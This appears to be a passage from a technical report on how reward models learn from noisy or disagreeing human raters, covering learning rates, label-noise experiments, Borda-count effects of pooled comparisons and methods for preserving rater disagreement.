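A developer could use the middle column to apply these results to a real reward model. In the linear model, η is the share of the error on an example that one update removes. If a reward model gives each answer in a comparison a 50% probability of being preferred, and including the rater's choice in an update raises her preferred answer to 51%, the update has removed one of the 50 percentage points of error, or 2%. The developer could measure this by running the update twice from the same starting weights, once with the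 comparison in the batch and once without it, and comparing the resulting probabilities.

This measure is inferred from the idealised model and is not an established test. It also has to be averaged over many comparisons, because the same update can remove very different shares on different pairs. Still, a typical share of 1 or 2% would suggest that the step size does not limit the benefit of having several raters.

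### Published training settings

Developers publish learning rates but not these shares. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model that the company trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, kept a language model's features fixed and trained a small network on top of them.

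| Reward model | Passes over the data | Batch size | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, first stage | 1 | 1,024 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cohere, second stage | Not given | 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Aouad and colleagues | 1 | 600 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 8 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pan and colleagues | Up to 600 | 64 to 2,048 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ |

All of these rates are far below 1, but they don't show that the models are far below the linear threshold, partly because of the optimiser. Most of these projects used Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate, whether the errors are large or small.

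The effect on the output depends on how many weights move together. Im and Li measured feature vectors with 4,096 entries and a norm of about 140. Changing every weight in a final layer applied to these features by 10⁻⁵ could change a score by up to 0.09. The billions of weights in the earlier layers also move, and their combined effect has to be measured.

A single learning rate also corresponds to many values of η, because the same change in the weights has a large effect along features that vary a lot and a small effect along others. Learning rate schedules complicate the comparison further, since training may run at the peak rate only briefly.

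A training stage with a lower learning rate can still give each comparison more influence if its batches are small enough. Under plain gradient descent, the influence of one comparison is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, though adaptive optimisers weaken this relationship. Cohere's second stage had a peak learning rate 13 times lower than its first, but its batches were 64 times smaller, so under plain gradient descent each comparison would have had nearly five times as much influence. That would make sense if the second set of labels was more reliable.

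Cohere also did some averaging before the update. Many of its labels were probabilities, some derived from ensembles of reward models and others from how strongly people preferred an answer. With the Bradley–Terry loss, training on the mean of several raters' choices produces exactly the mean of their separate updates. If Cohere used an ensemble's average probability as the label, the members' disagreement on that comparison added no noise to the student's weights.

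### More weights than comparisons

In the linear model, the student trains on several examples per weight, but a reward model usually trains on far fewer. For the smallest model that Aouad and colleagues trained, 300,000 comparisons is 0.0005 per weight. At that ratio, a linear student that started from random weights would have learned almost nothing.

Reward models learn from so little data because they start from a language model that has already learned useful features. The number of directions that matter is therefore much smaller than the number of weights. If 4,096 fixed features were enough, 300,000 comparisons would be 73 per learned weight. The 8,677 training comparisons in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets Afsharrad and colleagues used, would be only about two per learned weight. At that ratio, the advantage of several raters has barely begun to appear in the linear model.

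When a linear student has more weights than comparisons, it can usually match every label exactly, even if the raters disagree, because each label belongs to a different pair. Going over the data repeatedly leads the student to such an exact fit at any step size below 2. With repeated passes, a small step therefore only delays the student's memorising each rater's errors, and the developer has to limit the number of passes or stop early to prevent it.

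Cohere found that reward models memorise so readily that a second pass over the same comparisons caused "catastrophic collapse in performance", so the company trained in two stages. Similarly, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SCAN* that reward models that judge the individual steps of a mathematical solution quickly overfit wrong labels.

Other reward models have been trained successfully with many passes over the data. Afsharrad and colleagues used eight and kept the version that did best on comparisons held back from training. Their data, loss and learning rate all differed from Cohere's, so we can't tell from the two reports which difference mattered. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 600 passes but stopped after 30 in a row without improvement.

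### Experiments with wrong labels

The most direct evidence on label noise comes from experiments that deliberately corrupt the labels. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a share of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones and kept the learning rate fixed. Their labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a second test of reward models:

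| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A random label favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the choices, and replacing three-quarters reverses about 32%. The model still learned a good deal in both cases. This fits the Stein argument, in which random mistakes make the average update smaller without changing its direction.

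The same researchers also moved labels one level up or down at random. RewardBench accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest when every label had moved. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, and the upward and downward shifts largely cancel. This variation suggests that differences of about four points between single runs mean little, including the drop when a quarter of the labels were random.

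Aouad and colleagues tested noise on a larger scale. They used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the true standard. In the noisy condition, they drew each label from that model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They trained smaller models on these labels, used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers, and scored the selected answers with the large model.

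A small model's best score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both with and without noise. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how closely the growth followed the curve, not how much the noise lowered the reward. The test also favoured the student, because the mistakes followed the logistic curve that its loss assumes and fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality.

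Im and Li prove a related result for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume the features form two clusters with opposite correct choices, and that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are well separated, the error on new comparisons stays near zero until the share of flipped labels is within some distance of one half. That distance shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of comparisons, so with four times as many comparisons the limit is about twice as close to one half.

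Early in training, all the losses they study weight the labels nearly equally, so random flips only shorten the average update. With more comparisons, the student can detect a weaker average, so the tolerable share of flipped labels rises with N.

In all these experiments, random mistakes do much less damage than one might expect from their number. But they are a poor substitute for raters who disagree. As in the linear model, replacing one erratic rater with several equally erratic ones who share her standard does not help when each comparison gets a single label. Several raters help only if each has her own consistent errors.

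A method that filters out random mistakes can also remove useful disagreement. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the labels of similar answers and ignores a fixed share of labels, those that fit worst. In tests with artificially flipped labels, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. But if a minority of raters consistently applied a different standard, their labels would also fit badly, and the method would tend to discard them whether or not they were right.

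### Experiments with the learning rate

A learning rate that is too low can make a reward model much less accurate. In *SmolTulu* (2024), Alrashed trained two small reward models on the same comparisons. The one trained with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 4 scored 72.4% on RewardBench, while the one trained with a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 8 scored 58.6%. The batch size also differed, but the 53-fold difference in the rate is the more likely cause. The model with the lower rate had probably not finished learning, as happens to a linear student with a small step and few examples.

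Within a suitable range, the exact rate seems to matter less. Aouad and colleagues report that training worked at rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. In pilot runs with 75,000 comparisons, they tried 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the higher rate gave the lower loss on new comparisons every time.

Pan and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the share of flipped labels. SelectiveRM worked best at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at every noise level, but in the linear model, the best constant step for a run of a given length gets smaller as the labels get noisier. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because SelectiveRM excludes many of the wrong labels before it updates the weights, and early stopping limits how many of the rest it memorises. Varying the rate for ordinary training too would have tested the prediction better.

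Ding and colleagues come closer to varying the number of supervisors. They trained one step-level reward model on 101,000 solutions labelled by a single AI model, and another on 197,000 solutions labelled by three. The second did better, which they attribute partly to more varied data. But it also had nearly twice as many examples, and two of its three supervisors were new models of different sizes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from having several supervisors.

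None of these experiments varies the number of raters and the learning rate together. Researchers could do so by treating a large reward model as the true standard, as Aouad and colleagues did, and making ten altered copies of it that are equally accurate but have different stable errors. They would then have one, three or ten copies label the same comparisons, with one label per comparison, and train a student on each set of labels at several learning rates. They would repeat the single-rater condition with each of the ten copies so that the result doesn't depend on which copy they chose.

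If real reward models behave like the idealised Bradley–Terry student, the advantage of ten raters over one should be largest at low learning rates, given enough comparisons, and should shrink towards zero as the rate rises. If ten raters were reliably worse than one at high rates while training remained stable, real reward models would have a threshold like the linear model's.

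## When supervisors disagree about what is good

So far, every supervisor has been an imperfect copy of one true teacher. But two groups of raters may have different standards without either being mistaken. In that case, a smaller step size still brings the student closer to the average of its supervisors, but that average may not be the right target.

### Two groups with different rules

Let the first group label by a rule A_1 and the second by a rule A_2, where A_1 and A_2 are unit vectors with cosine similarity c. The first group provides a share p of the labels. To keep the calculation short, we assume that every rater follows her group's rule exactly.

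With very small steps, the student settles at the average teacher, pA_1 + (1 − p)A_2. Its distance from A_1 is 1 − p times the distance between the two rules, whose square is 2(1 − c). The generalisation error is half the squared distance, so

error for the first group = (1 − p)² (1 − c)

error for the second group = p² (1 − c)

With p = 0.8 and unrelated rules (c = 0), the error is 0.04 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. A student that always answered zero would be better for the second group, since its error would be 0.5.

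The disagreement D is 2p(1 − p)(1 − c), and with larger steps both groups' errors rise by half of it times the usual factor:

added error = [η/(2 − η)] p(1 − p)(1 − c)

At η = 1, the errors become (1 − p)(1 − c) and p(1 − c), or 0.20 and 0.80. On average, each group has the same error as if the student had copied one randomly chosen supervisor. Reducing the step from 1 to nearly zero lowers both errors by 0.16 but leaves the gap between the groups at 0.60.

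A developer has other options, which the table compares for the same two groups:

| Training | First group (80%) | Second group (20%) | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, η = 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| All labels, very small step | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| First group's labels only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Groups weighted equally, very small step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A separate student for each group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

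Among single students, the second row has the lowest average error, and the fourth has the lowest error for whichever group is worse off. The developer can't work out from the mathematics which of these to aim for.

The labels alone can't be used to tell whether the groups have different standards or share one standard and make errors. If the groups are equally large and c = 0, the same labels could come from raters who share one true rule, halfway between A_1 and A_2, and who have an accuracy of 0.71 with errors in opposite directions. The average teacher, rescaled to length 1, would then match the true rule exactly. If the groups really have different standards, a student that learns this rescaled average has an error of 0.29 for both.

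### What the disagreement might mean

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and disagreement means something different in each. In the first, raters extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. Disagreement is then mostly noise, and a majority verdict is usually enough. Coyne assigns the raters in OpenAI's 2022 work to this role because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences".

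In the second role, raters supply evidence. A majority can be more reliable than one person on a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of the answer, and a majority vote discards it.

In the third, raters have some authority to decide, like a small legislature. Coyne suggests this for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. The raters must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. Few existing groups of raters meet those conditions. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. This seems right, because the same raters may be making errors about doses and expressing values about politics.

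In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often mistake legitimate differences for noise. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, while another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge AI responses to 107 prompts on local topics, with three responses per prompt. Three participants judged each response, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each accepted by two or more participants, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of them accepted.

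That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each response independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they belong to groups with different standards. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such groups, though Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. A reward model can also give high scores to several answers, so ranking one first doesn't mean rejecting the rest.

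Ghafouri and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that some disagreement reflects no values at all. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where someone rated an identical exchange more than once and changed their score by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 other cases, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. The researchers attributed four to misreading or similar problems and counted only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general.

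In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a rating of 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

Discarding inconsistent raters changes the verdicts. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering would then favour strict raters whether or not they were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces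 better reward models.

Asking raters the same question more than once can separate stable differences between them from momentary ones. It can't show whether a stable difference comes from an error or from different values, so the developer still has to decide which of Coyne's roles the raters have.

### What pooled comparisons recover

A reward model usually receives the two answers and the choice between them, but not who made it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input. It proves that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

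Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest point of the loss, each answer's predicted rate of winning equals its actual rate:

average over b of σ(r_a − r_b) = Borda count of a

The left side rises with r_a, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the candidates, and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

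Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B with 60% of raters and C with 60%, while everyone prefers B to C:

| Answer | Borda count | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |

Training on all the choices gives B the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training gives A the highest reward instead, and Halpern and colleagues identify this method with another voting rule, the Copeland rule. Training on all the choices would also favor A if C, which no rater ranks first, were left out.

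Borda counts favour answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. This can produce a good compromise, but critics have long complained that it can also produce a bland one.

Borda counts can also conflict with average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it gives an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of the choices favor answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

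If the minority gained only 2 units, including the information would give an average loss of 0.4, but people would make the same choices. If everyone always picks what they prefer, no method can distinguish these cases using only the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that the problem disappears when the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Graded labels also avoid the problem, because least-squares training on them recovers the average benefit, as the linear student does with small steps. But the average gives more influence to people who have extreme preferences or who exaggerate.

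The next stage of training can magnify a majority's preference. When the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, its ideal probability for each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the developer trains it. If supervisors split 80–20 between two answers, the preferred answer's reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. If the two answers started out equally likely, the language model produces the preferred one 80% of the time at β = 1 and 98.5% of the time at β = 3.

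Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so they can't score each answer independently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can't happen in the Gaussian case of the previous section, because the student learns a positively weighted average of the raters' directions. If every rater's direction ranks one answer above another, the average does too.

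The link to Borda is also looser for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the language model's final probabilities as the outcome of an election. If every voter ranks all the answers and the starting probabilities are equal, DPO orders the answers as Borda does. But it violates two principles about adding voters that the standard probabilistic form of Borda satisfies, including the principle that an extra voter who ranks an answer first should not hurt that answer.

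### Methods that keep the disagreement

One approach is to predict how far judgements vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(prefers a to b) = Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve indicates that something outside the model's input affects how people judge the answer.

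They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The models received no information about which criterion a rater had used, but the method detected this hidden context. The answers themselves explained only 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data.

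The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did so in 32.1% of cases when the researchers ranked answers by the mean, but in only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which gives a strong objection from a few raters more weight than mild approval from many. This rule suits safety but could be a poor one for political opinions.

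A judge can also learn to predict the share of people who would prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show that one label per comparison is enough. If the judge predicts a share p and the label y is 1 or 0, its reward is

1 − (p − y)²

If 70% of people prefer the second answer, a judge earns the highest average reward by predicting 0.7. Given 50,000 labels, a judge trained this way on one label for each of 50,000 comparisons predicted the shares better than a judge trained on ten labels for each of 5,000 comparisons (mean squared error of 0.076 versus 0.097), though the two also differed in training method. The "people" were personas simulated by Google's Gemini model, and their preferences may vary less than those of a real population, or in different ways.

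Separate reward models for each group remove both errors in the two-group calculation, but the smaller group's model learns more slowly because it gets only a fifth of the labels. The developer also needs to know which group each rater belongs to. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers can't identify hidden types of rater from choices between two answers, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Even when the groups are known, members of the same group may disagree.

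A developer who must use one model can instead protect the group it serves worst. Coyne describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives groups with larger accumulated losses more weight in training. In the two-group model, weighting the groups equally minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors. This cuts the second group's error from 0.64 to 0.25, but raises the first group's from 0.04 to 0.25 and the average over everyone from 0.16 to 0.25. The result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups, because a group with 1% of the people would also receive half the weight.

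### Majority votes compared with all the ratings

When a large panel in the two-group model gives every item a yes-or-no label by majority vote, the first group wins every dispute. With p = 0.8 and c = 0, a student trained on those labels agrees with the first group on everything and contradicts the second on 50% of inputs. Under the Gaussian assumptions of the previous section, a student that learns from all the individual labels in small steps contradicts the first group on 7.8% of inputs and the second on 42.2%. Voting causes fewer contradictions overall, 10% compared with 14.7%, but all of them are with the minority group.

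*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement in real ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. The researchers made five training sets from the five-point toxicity ratings and trained seven language models on each set with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

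| Training data | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress it. But averages hide disagreement too, and they worked about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to have come from using everyone's opinion, including how strongly they held it. Keeping every rating but reducing it to yes or no also did worse, lowering toxicity by only 0.198.

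The majority vote may have done badly partly because the most common rating often fell short of a majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater, and with about three raters and five levels, ties must have been frequent. The training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many ratings as averaging, and only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings. Averaging, voting and using a single rater each gave one rating per response, so the comparison among those three is fairer.

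The test also assumes that lower toxicity is always better. It can show which method best reduces toxicity as GPT-4o-mini judges it, but not which best preserves the views of people who disagree about what is toxic.

Ali and colleagues came closer to that question by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The difference between averaging and voting was larger, at 0.071. Agreement within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreement would remain after dividing raters by sex, politics or ethnicity.

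### When a system has to give one answer

A common reply is that a deployed system must often act on one answer, however much its developer knows about the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues, whom Coyne quotes, agree that because no classifier can please every user, "we have to make a choice". Their method, jury learning, predicts how each rater would label an item and lets the developer choose which groups are on the jury and in what proportions.

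Majority rule is the usual way to settle such disputes. Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people vote on many questions, because those who lose on one can win on another. That reason does not apply in the two-group model, because the second group loses every dispute.

A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing between its supervisors' views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three kinds of model that could do so: one that presents a range of reasonable answers, one that users can steer towards a perspective, and one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. For example, a reply about Malaysia's independence can give both dates and explain them.

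A content filter has to show a comment or hide it. If it predicts that 30% of people would find the comment harmful, it shows the comment under a majority rule but hides it under a rule with a 20% threshold. With this prediction, the developer can change the rule without collecting the labels again, but still has to decide which rule is fairer. A filter trained only on majority verdicts may not be able to distinguish a comment that 30% of people find harmful from one that nobody does.
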